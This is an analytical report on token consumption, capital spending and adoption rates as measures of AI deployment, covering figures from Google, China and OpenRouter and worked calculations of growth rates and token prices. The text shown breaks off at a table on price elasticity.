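# Token consumption and capital investment as indicators of AI deployment

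## What token counts, investment totals and adoption rates measure

Public discussion of how widely artificial intelligence (AI) has spread relies mostly on three kinds of figures. Token counts measure how much text and other data AI models process. Investment totals measure how much money goes into AI, mainly into chips and data centers. Adoption rates measure the share of people or firms that use it. These figures cover different stages of a process that begins with an order for chips and sometimes ends with useful work, though news reports often treat a rise in any of them simply as growth in AI.

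### Tokens

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for software developers, gives the example of the sentence "ChatGPT is great!", which becomes the six tokens "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the same token as the word after it.

The product name breaks into pieces because a tokenizer's vocabulary is based on how often strings of text occur. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) explains that the usual training methods start from a large body of text and repeatedly merge neighboring fragments, guided by their frequency, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in fragments. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters, or three-quarters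 of a word, per token. Images and other data are also converted into tokens, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

Providers sort tokens by the part they play in a request:

- **Input tokens** are the ones the model reads: the user's question and any documents, instructions or earlier conversation that come with it.
- **Output tokens** are the ones the model writes.
- **Reasoning tokens** are hidden working that the model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that users do not see them in the answer but pay for them as output.
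- **Cached tokens** are input that the provider has already processed and reuses at a lower price, for instance when someone asks a second question about the same contract.

A hypothetical request shows how much these categories matter. Suppose a model reads 8,000 cached tokens of a contract and 2,000 tokens of new material, then writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 300-token answer. The total is 12,300 tokens, but the answer the user sees is only 300. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and All Things How lists $0.50 per million for cached input. At those prices, the request costs about 7 cents. Output, including the reasoning, makes up 19% of the tokens and 80% of the cost.

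*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in economic terms, classing input and reasoning tokens as intermediate products and only the output that reaches the user as final output. A plain token total adds the two together, whereas gross domestic product counts bread but does not separately add the flour used to make it.

### Training, inference, capital expenditure and adoption

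Developers train a model once, using a computer to adjust its internal numbers over a vast body of data. They then run the finished model many times to answer requests, a process called inference. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes training as a single intense burst that can use tens of gigawatt-hours of electricity over weeks or months, and inference as a continuous flow in which each query uses a fraction of a watt-hour. Published token totals generally count inference, but the chips that companies buy are used for both training and inference.

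Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. It leaves out wages and electricity bills. Much AI-related capex comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. China's Alibaba spent 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) on capex in 2025 (Gordon 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). "AI investment" can also mean money that investors put into AI companies, such as the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026. This differs from capex because the company may spend the money on salaries or keep it in the bank.

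An adoption rate is the share of people or firms that report using AI, by a stated definition and over a stated period. The definition and the period both strongly affect the rate. A survey that asks people whether they have ever tried a chatbot will find more users than one that asks whether they used one yesterday. Gordon gives 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao over a holiday in February 2026, but to turn that count into an adoption rate, a reader has to decide which population to divide by.

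### The chain from investment to value

Investment pays for chips and data centers, which provide computing capacity, the amount of calculation that installed AI chips can do. Analysts often state this capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. AI models use the capacity to process tokens as they perform tasks, and some of those tasks create value. Each published figure measures one step in this sequence, and an increase at one step may not lead to an increase at the next.

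| Stage | Figures that measure it | What can break the link to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Capex, funding rounds | Construction delays; higher prices for the same chips |
| Computing capacity | H100 equivalents, megawatts | Chips that train models or stand idle |
| Tokens | Token counts | Models that need more tokens for the same task |
| Tasks | Adoption rates, counts of completed work | Work that is wrong or that nobody needed |
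| Value | Revenue, profit, time saved | |

Buying AI chips does not guarantee a proportionate rise in tokens processed, because chips can sit idle. Evidence on how much capacity goes unused is thin and comes partly from interested parties. Laurent Gil of Cast AI put enterprise use of AI chips at 5% of what the hardware could do, in a statement quoted by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, when it launched a body to set standards for AI costs. Cast AI sells software that cuts cloud bills, so it has a reason to find waste, and the figure covers companies that run their own AI rather than the hyperscalers.

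Token counts track the number of tasks completed even less closely. He et al. point out that a small model that writes long reasoning can reach the same answer as a large model that writes very little, so token counts for the same task can differ greatly. Agents, systems in which a model works through many steps, calling tools and reading the results, add to this variation because they often reread the same material at each step. China's daily token total rose from more than 140 trillion in March 2026 to more than 500 trillion in June. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) mentions agents' repeated reading as one source of demand and notes that the figure measures processing, not users. The increase does not show that China got three and a half times as much work out of AI in June as in March.

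Some companies have tried to measure the work AI does instead of the tokens it uses. *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, dismisses raw token consumption as a vanity metric and offers "agentic work units" instead. The formula for these units gives results specific to each customer, so they may help a manager follow one department over time, but nobody can add them up across an economy.

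Adoption rates count the people who use AI for any task, however often they use it. A person who asks for one recipe a month counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day. Token use can therefore multiply while adoption stays flat, and adoption can rise quickly with only a modest number of tokens.

Token usage would indicate how much value AI creates if tokens turned into tasks, and tasks into value, at steady rates. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, called token usage a key indicator of the AI industry's capacity to create value. Gordon calls turning tokens into profits the biggest unresolved question in Chinese AI, and much the same question in the United States. Revenue is closer to value than token usage is, but customers sometimes pay for work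 that brings them nothing, and free users get value without paying. Companies often state revenue as a run rate, a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, which assumes that the recent pace will hold.

### Deployment and capability

Every stage of the chain concerns deployment, which is the use of AI systems for real tasks by people and organizations. Capability is what a system can do when tested, regardless of how widely it is used. A model can be more capable than any before it and still add little to usage figures if its developer limits its release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that it had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was keeping that model's release limited while it tested safeguards against misuse in hacking.

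The more common gap is between what widely available models can do and what people do with them. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, tried to measure it in March 2026. They took the tasks in each occupation that language models could in theory speed up and checked which ones appeared as automated, work-related use in records from Anthropic's Claude. *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*, a summary of the study, reports that for computer and mathematical jobs, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while 33% appeared in the records. The records leave out work that people do with competing models, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

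OpenAI calls this gap a "capability overhang", but it has used the term in two senses. One of its reports compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people and countries get from it, which is a later stage than use.

Observers disagree about why the gap exists. OpenAI says that people and institutions have yet to catch up with the tools. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* notes that such a warning is also advertising, and that AI may not be ready for use everywhere. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that people talk of a gap to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly fit what customers want. A low adoption rate is consistent with all of these explanations, and choosing between them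 would require evidence of what happened when people tried the tools on their own work.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the thing a forecaster wants to predict, a coincident indicator changes along with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. For example, permits for new homes tend to change direction before the wider economy does, because builders take out permits before they hire crews. Payroll employment moves with the economy. The average length of unemployment lags, since people who lost their jobs in a recession may still be looking for work after it ends.

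The Conference Board (2024), a US research group, combines permits with nine other series in an index that it says signals turning points in the economy about seven months ahead. The index can be wrong. In December 2024 the Conference Board reported the index's first monthly rise since February 2022, yet it expected the US economy to have grown 2.7% in 2024.

Capital spending can be a leading indicator of AI use, because a company must install chips before it can serve tokens with them. It can also follow use, since companies sometimes order chips because demand has already outgrown what they have. Token counts seem to track use as it happens, while surveys that take months to collect and publish lag behind it.

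### Who publishes the figures

Most of the raw numbers come from companies. Listed companies must report capital spending in their accounts, but token totals such as Google's are voluntary, and a company can choose when to announce one and what to include. Government bodies also publish figures. TechNode (2026) reports that a deputy head of China's National Bureau of Statistics announced the March 2026 token total at a press briefing, and it links the total to the rapid commercialization of AI. Researchers use whatever data they can get. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* describes economists who studied stock prices using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models.

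Publishing a measure changes people's behavior. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for raising it, and token counts are easy to raise. Tech workers already call running up AI use freely "tokenmaxxing". PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Is Being Measured in Tokens, but the Metric Falls Short* warns that high token use inside a company often reflects clumsy prompts or wasteful agents.

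### Tokens and kilowatt-hours

People often explain why tokens matter by comparing them with units of electricity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter". He and colleagues treat the token as the successor to the kilowatt-hour of the industrial age and the bandwidth of the information age. Litowitz and colleagues draw up a balance sheet in tokens, adapting the method of the physicist David MacKay, who converted every source and use of energy into kilowatt-hours per person per day.

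Comparing tokens to electricity has merit. Providers meter tokens and bill for them, and each token takes electricity and machine time to produce. Some tokens are worth more than others, but the same is true of kilowatt-hours, which can light an operating room or an empty office.

Token counts are hard to compare across suppliers because a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, has no fixed size. Roberts and colleagues ran the same texts through ten tokenizers and found that the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20–50% between the extremes for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. In an example from the University of New Mexico, a Russian sentence takes 28 tokens in GPT-4, 14 in GPT-5 and 27 in Claude. Token size can also change for a customer who stays with one supplier. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer that turns the same input into up to 1.35 times as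 many tokens as before, so a company that switched from the previous model could see its input count rise without sending any more text.

The energy needed to produce a token varies more than the token's length. Litowitz and colleagues cite estimates from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, a twentyfold range that depends on model size. The FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, regards a token from a small classifier (a model that only sorts items into categories) as a different good from a token produced by a reasoning model. In *AI Token Price Normalization*, Rubin (2026) prefers to compare tokens with processor cycles. That is a better comparison, because buyers learned long ago not to choose a computer by clock speed alone.

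Standards may solve part of the problem. The Linux Foundation's new body plans to publish definitions covering input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, and Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026) reported in December that China was still working out its rules for metering and billing. Such rules can settle which tokens to include in a total, but tokens from different models would still not be equivalent units, unlike kilowatt-hours, which are the same whether they come from a coal plant or a solar panel.

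## How to read a published token count

Companies usually announce token totals in speeches and earnings calls, and they rarely define them. Before comparing a total with anything else, a reader should check five things, in this order:

1. Which products does it cover? Google gives one total for all its products and a much smaller one for outside developers, who reach its models through an API (a connection that lets one program call another).
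2. Which kinds of token does it include? The earlier example of a question about a contract would add 12,300 tokens to a full count, 2,300 to a count of output and 300 to a count of what users see.
3. What period does it cover? Publishers quote tokens per minute, day, week, month and year.
4. Which tokenizer produced it? The same text gives different counts in different models, and sometimes in successive versions of one model.
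5. Did a person ask for the output? Search engines now write AI summaries for people who only typed a search.

The easiest mistake is to mix up time periods. On Google's *Q4 earnings call*, chief executive Pichai (2026) said outside developers were using over 10 billion tokens a minute. The investor Tunguz converted this to "an annualized run rate of over 430 trillion". But a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 430 trillion is the monthly figure, and the annual figure at that rate would be about 5,300 trillion.

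Pichai said nearly 350 Google customers each used more than 100 billion tokens in December alone, a pace of 1.2 trillion a year. That threshold is slightly higher than the one for Microsoft, which had over 250 customers on course for 1 trillion a year. The thresholds therefore don't support Tunguz's inference, from the same comparison, that Microsoft's largest customers use far more.

To interpret a growth figure, a reader needs the starting amount and the two dates being compared. TechNode reports Tencent's statement that its model Hunyuan 3 drew 68 times more token calls than Hunyuan 2 in its first week, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used Hunyuan 2. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), Microsoft reported that token processing by customers of its Foundry service was growing by roughly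 30% a quarter. At that rate, the volume would nearly triple in a year, but Microsoft has not given the volume itself.

### Google's total for all its products

In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) reported 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Pichai (2025) reported 980 trillion in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion that October.

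The gaps between these points range from two to twelve months, so the raw multiples are not comparable. The average monthly growth factor is the nth root of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one, where n is the number of months between them. From October 2025 to May 2026, for instance, the count grew 2.46-fold in seven months, and the seventh root of 2.46 is about 1.14, or growth of about 14% a month.

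| Interval | Tokens a month, start and end | Growth | Monthly rate | A full year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – May 2025 | 9.7 trillion → 480 trillion | 49× | 38% | 49× |
| May – July 2025 | 480 trillion → 980 trillion | 2.0× | 43% | 72× |
| July – October 2025 | 980 trillion → 1.3 quadrillion | 1.3× | 10% | 3.1× |
| October 2025 – May 2026 | 1.3 quadrillion → 3.2 quadrillion | 2.5× | 14% | 4.7× |

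The two middle rows are unreliable because they depend on when Google measured its token totals, and only the announcement dates are certain. Google announced the 980 trillion in July 2025, but The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* dates the figure to June. If June is right, the total doubled in one month and then grew by only 7% a month until October. Neither growth rate is reliable enough to annualize.

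The Decoder pointed out in October 2025 that growth had slowed, which Google had not mentioned in its presentation. Growth then picked up again, from at most 10% a month to about 14%. The yearly multiple has still fallen, from 49-fold in the year to May 2025 to more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025 and 6.7-fold (Google rounds it to seven) in the year to May 2026. But monthly volume rose by more tokens in the year to May 2026 (2.7 quadrillion) than in the year to May 2025 (about 470 trillion). It is therefore fair to say either that growth is slowing or that it is accelerating, depending on whether one measures it in percentages or tokens.

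Spread over the 31 days of May, 3.2 quadrillion tokens is about 103 trillion a day, or 1.2 billion a second.

Pichai said the total covered tokens processed "across our surfaces", but he didn't list the surfaces or separate input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. The total may also include use by Google's own engineers. Pichai said that the company's internal tools for developers were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. That would be about 3% of the total, too little to matter much yet, though this internal use was doubling every few weeks at the time.

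### Google's count for outside developers

Google has reported the narrower count, which is easier to interpret, every quarter since October 2025. Pichai (2026) described it in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* as tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers", so it excludes Search, the Gemini app and Google's other consumer products.

| Occasion | Tokens a minute | The same rate over 30 days |
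|---|---|---|
| Results for Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 302 trillion |
| Results for Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | 432 trillion |
| Results for Q1 2026 | over 16 billion | 691 trillion |
| I/O conference, May 2026 | about 19 billion | 821 trillion |
| Results for Q2 2026 | about 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| Results for Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

The last figure comes from the results that Alphabet, Google's parent company, published on October 28, 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists it with the earlier ones. Developers' use grew about 4.6-fold in a year, and by autumn 2026 it roughly matched what all of Google's products had processed a year before. Alphabet put the latest quarterly increase at 40%, while the rounded figures, "about 22" and "nearly 32", give 45%. Both percentages are consistent with those figures, and a reader who computes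 growth from rounded figures should expect errors of this size.

In May 2026 Google published both counts on the same day, so they can be compared. Developers used 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month, which is roughly a quarter of the monthly total of 3.2 quadrillion. This assumes that the total includes developers' traffic, and Pichai's comment that it also reflects "how others are building" suggests that it does. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 23%, so developers' use has grown slightly faster than everything else at Google. About three-quarters of the total still comes from Google's own products and staff.

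Google has also reported how many cloud customers each used at least a trillion tokens over the previous twelve months. The number rose from nearly 150 in October 2025 to 330 in April 2026 and nearly 500 in July, so the growth in token use did not come only from a few very large customers. However, because the threshold is measured in tokens, a customer can reach it by switching to a model that reasons at greater length.

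Developers' demand may have grown faster than the token count. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that Google remained "supply constrained". A supply-constrained company reports only the tokens it had the capacity to serve, so a jump in its count can mean that it added chips rather than customers.

### China's totals

China's National Data Administration publishes average daily token usage for the whole country. Its director, Liu Liehong, told reporters on March 24, 2026 that usage had exceeded 140 trillion tokens a day so far that month (Zhu, *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*). Usage was 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024. It therefore grew 1,400-fold in a little over two years, though the multiple is that large mainly because the starting figure was so small.

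Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, cites third-party trackers that put China near 180 trillion a day in February 2026. The official series, if it rose smoothly, would have stood at about 125 trillion that month, so the trackers were more than 40% higher. Matsuoka does not describe how they counted, but several differences could produce such a gap:

- **Timing.** The Lunar New Year fell in February, and Chinese chatbots drew very heavy use over the holiday. A February peak could exceed the March average.
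- **Video.** Matsuoka puts a ten-second generated clip at 350,000 tokens, so a tracker that includes video will count more than one that leaves it out. It would take about 115 million clips a day to fill the 40 trillion between the two published figures, however. Users of Google's video model Veo 3 had made 230 million clips in total by October 2025, so video probably explains only part of the gap.
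- **Borders.** One count may include foreign customers of Chinese providers while the other stops at users in China.
- **Double counting.** When a cloud company hosts another firm's model, both may report the same tokens.

Even the official numbers are hard to reconcile with each other. CnTechPost gives the daily average as just over 1 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end, with 21.1 quadrillion for the whole year. If the daily figure had grown by a steady percentage, the annual total would be only about 8 quadrillion, and if it had grown in a straight line, about 18 quadrillion. Either most of the rise came early in the year, or the annual total covers more than the daily average does.

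Estimates from outside government differ by much more. The market research firm IDC expected China to use 40 quadrillion tokens in 2026, 20 times as many as in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). That implies about 2 quadrillion for 2025, a tenth of the official total. The 2026 forecast is also lower than March's official pace of 140 trillion a day, which comes to 51 quadrillion a year. IDC must have been counting something narrower, so its 20-fold growth rate should not be applied to the government's base.

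The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Taken at face value, this means one company accounted for six-sevenths of the national total. Doubao had about 100 million daily users at its holiday peak, so the count works out to 1.2 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could generate by chatting. ByteDance also sells models to other businesses under the Doubao name, and the count very likely includes their traffic.

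The latest national figure is more than 500 trillion a day for June 2026, which would mean that growth sped up from 12% a month in the first quarter to 53% a month in the second. Agents or wider coverage could have caused a jump of that size. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes a report from a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and others. It puts the June figure at nearly four times that of December 2025, which implies a December figure above 125 trillion. The official series gives 100 trillion for December, so usage grew either fourfold or fivefold in six months, depending on which December figure is used.

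Repetition adds no evidence here. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), from the Communist Party's main newspaper, gives the same 500 trillion without naming who counted it.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter handles traffic to rival companies' models and can break it down by week and by model. Matsuoka considers it the most useful neutral sample. Its volume rose from about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 to over 31 trillion in late May 2026. Requests from agents overtook those from people around the start of February 2026.

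The sample is small, though, and its users are unusual. OpenRouter's 31 trillion tokens a week is 4.4 trillion a day, less than a twentieth of what Google alone was processing. OpenRouter appeals to developers who like to switch between models, often to save money. A large company with a contract at one provider has little reason to use it, and people who chat in an app don't use it at all. Some of its growth also comes from developers who used to buy directly from the model companies, which raises OpenRouter's count without raising the world total.

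Market shares on OpenRouter need particular care. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from under 2% of its tokens in late 2024 to more than half in early 2026. That is good evidence that developers who shop around had moved to them, but not much evidence about banks or hospitals. Token share also differs from spending share. In late May 2026, Anthropic had about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens and 42% of its revenue.

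In June 2026, China's *Securities Daily* mistakenly reported OpenRouter's volume for one week as the total for AI models worldwide. The headline ranked Chinese models first in the world.

Adding two of the larger totals gives a rough minimum for worldwide token consumption. Google's 103 trillion tokens a day in May 2026 and China's 140 trillion a day in March should overlap very little, since Google offers few of its services in China. Together they come to more than 240 trillion a day, or over 7 quadrillion a month, not counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. The sum mixes tokens of different sizes, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

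### When the tokenizer changes

A new tokenizer accounts for a larger share of the growth in a token count when use is growing slowly. The one in Claude Opus 4.7 can raise an input count up to 1.35-fold with no change in use. If Google had made a change of that size for all its traffic between May 2025 and May 2026, the material it processed would have grown about 4.9-fold instead of 6.7-fold, which is still a large increase. But a 1.35-fold change across all of Google's developer traffic would account for nearly all of the 38% rise in its token count for developers between the first and second quarters of 2026. When comparing two quarters, or two companies, it therefore helps to check whether the models changed in between.

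### Does Google's total measure use or computing effort?

The Decoder argued in 2025 that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use or practical value. It said the growth probably came mainly from the spread of reasoning models, citing an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. It also noted that Google does not separate text from images, audio and video, which can take far more tokens.

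Dividing the tokens by the number of users supports the first part of this criticism. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. If those people accounted for all the tokens that did not come from outside developers, each would have used an average of about 950,000 a month, or some 23,000 English words a day. That is far more AI text than the average user reads, so most of the total must be either images and video or material that users never see, such as web pages that a model reads before it writes a summary.

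Matsuoka objects particularly to counting tokens that are generated automatically. When a company inserts summaries into search results at its own discretion, the token count "measures product strategy, not willingness to pay". He gives four more reasons to distrust published growth rates: developers move to the platforms that publish data, Chinese providers sell below cost, agents reread the same material, and companies tend to publish token figures only when the figures are spectacular. Allowing for all five, he judges that underlying demand is growing two- to threefold a year, not the four- to sevenfold in the headlines. He does not calculate the size of each effect.

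Some of these objections apply more to the level of a count than to its growth. Automatic summaries inflate Google's monthly total, but they speed up its growth only if their share is rising, and between October 2025 and May 2026 developers' traffic grew faster than the rest. The last objection fits the company-wide total well. Pichai gave that total in October 2025 and at the I/O conference in May 2026, but not on the three earnings calls from Q4 2025 to Q2 2026, while the developer count has appeared every quarter.

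Usage figures also suggest that people were using Google's AI much more. In the year to May 2026, the Gemini app's monthly users went from 400 million to more than 900 million, and its daily requests grew more than sevenfold, about as fast as the company's tokens. If longer processing per request had caused most of the token growth, one would expect requests to have grown much more slowly. The app is only one of Google's products, so these figures do not show whether the same is true of Search. Pichai made a fairly modest claim for the token total, calling people's stories of using AI the best measure of progress and tokens "another great proxy", with "many representing a problem being solved".

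An estimate of how many chips or how much electricity Google needs should include the hidden reasoning and the unrequested summaries, because they use computing power just as a requested answer does. The developer count is a better measure of demand, because someone outside Google decided to send that traffic.

That count has also provided a first test of Matsuoka's view. He argued in July 2026 that companies had begun economizing on tokens in the second quarter, so earlier growth rates should be treated as upper limits until two quarters of new data came in. In the first of those quarters, Google's developer count rose by 40%, about as fast as before and equivalent to 3.8-fold a year. Google may have taken some of that business from competitors. Rijo cites Comscore data showing a shift toward Google in the consumer market, where Gemini's share of US prompts to seven AI assistants rose from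 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June.

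## How to tell whether more tokens mean more work done

Any token count is the product of three numbers:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Users multiplied by tasks per user gives the number of tasks, which is usually what people want to learn from a token count. Tokens per task can change for reasons that have nothing to do with how much work gets done. Suppose an insurance company, invented for this example, records the following over a year:

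| | January | December | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.25× |
| Tasks per user per week | 20 | 32 | 1.6× |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5× |
| Tokens per week | 100 million | 1 billion | 10× |

The company's token count rose tenfold, but the number of tasks its staff gave AI only doubled, from 20,000 to 40,000 a week. Tokens per task therefore rose fivefold. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and log 2 ÷ log 10 is 0.30. By this measure, about 30% of the growth came from more tasks and 70% from more tokens per task.

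Publishers seldom release all three numbers. Some release request counts, which allow a partial check. Requests to the Gemini app, for instance, grew about as fast as Google's token count. But a request is a single call to a model, and an agent may make dozens of calls to finish one task, so tokens per task can rise even when tokens per request stay the same.

Tasks also differ in size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more computing power on the same task from using more because the task is larger. A fivefold rise in tokens per task could be good value for the insurance company if its staff used to ask for summaries of claims and now have agents settle the claims. If they still ask for the same summaries, the company is paying for extra processing. The token count is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to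 know what the tasks were, and preferably how long a person would have taken to do them.

### What changes the number of tokens per task

Some reasoning models generate far more hidden reasoning than others. Mimetiq's *The tokenmaxxing hangover* reports that Gemini 3 Flash's list price is 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but that it cost 38% more across real tasks. If the two models used a similar mix of input and output, Gemini 3 Flash must have used about seven times as many tokens (1.38 ÷ 0.20 = 6.9). Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models generally use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks, though the gap depends on the kind of problem. A developer who switches from a closed model to an open one can therefore raise OpenRouter's token count without getting more work done.

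Agents add tokens mainly by rereading. In a simple design, the model rereads everything so far at every step. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 2,000 at each step reads 580,000 tokens over 20 steps, of which only 48,000 are new. Over 40 steps it reads 1.96 million, or 3.4 times as many, because the rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

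Most of those repeated tokens can come from a cache, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. At the Opus 4.7 prices given earlier, input for the 20-step job costs about 51 cents if the provider caches all the repeated text and $2.90 if it caches none. He et al. link the spread of agents to the growth in OpenRouter's weekly volume, from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. An unknown share of that 68-fold increase is repeated text.

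If an agent retries a task until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average. A more reliable model that raises the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the average from 2 attempts to 1.25. If each attempt uses the same number of tokens, token use falls by 37.5% for the same number of finished tasks.

Models can also learn to solve the same problem with fewer output tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes a comparison by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, using 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score on its low-effort setting with 5 million. Measured by output tokens, AI use would have appeared to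 fall 88%, even though the score was the same.

Developers get these savings partly by training small models to imitate larger ones, which is called distillation, and partly by training models to reason more briefly. gu-log reports that Anthropic cut much of the wordiness from its models' reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Denain responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that reasoning would make AI persistently expensive because developers pay for training once but users pay for long reasoning on every request. Denain accepts much of this but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. That argument applies to a fixed problem, while Ord's concern is the hardest problem a model can solve at the time. Because people keep moving on to harder problems, tokens per task can rise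 across the market even while each task takes fewer than it did a year earlier.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped. Its method has three steps:

1. Pick a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.
2. Go through the models that reach that score in order of release, and keep each one that is cheaper than all those before it.
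3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. The slope gives the rate of decline.

For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, this leaves six models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost 12 cents in December 2024. (Epoch AI averages input and output prices, with three times the weight on input.) The line fitted to the six models' prices falls 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and many scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

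The fastest price decline in that range, 900-fold per year for GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, is based on only four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell about 53-fold in that time, so the annual rate assumes that the same pace continues for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. The slowest decline, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test, covers 18 months.

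Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they generate so many tokens per answer that a price per token is misleading, and its price data end in early 2025. Where it could check the cost of a whole benchmark run, that cost usually fell about as fast as the token price. In the case where the two differed most, the cost of a run fell 200-fold a year while the token price fell 400-fold.

Estimates based on the full cost of a task vary widely too. Denain puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of capability. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis of two coding benchmarks, found that the cost of a given score halved about every two months, or about 64-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues on "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems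 and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Denain adds that distilled models do especially well on questions that resemble benchmarks, so the savings on ordinary work are probably smaller. Forecasters who rely on this rate should check whether their conclusions hold at both 5-fold and 50-fold a year.

The average price customers pay per token has hardly changed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter. The price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet throughout 2025 developers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they had moved to better models. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a combined benchmark index in January and 0.44 in December.

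Sellers price new models to encourage this. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Demirer and colleagues found that closed models almost never changed price after release. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds steady price declines among economy and mid-priced models but no clear trend among the most expensive ones, where buyers pay a premium for reasoning.

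The price at fixed capability is the right one for estimating what today's job will cost next year, while the average price paid is the right one for converting a token forecast into revenue. If the revenue forecast instead used a fixed-capability price that falls 50-fold a year, it would show the industry earning almost nothing.

### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Price elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. An elasticity of −1 means that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1%. Spending is price times quantity, so if the size of the elasticity is *e*, spending changes in proportion to price raised to the power 1 − *e*. Here is what happens when the price halves:

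| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| −1 | 2× | unchanged |
| −1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| −2 | 4× | 2× |

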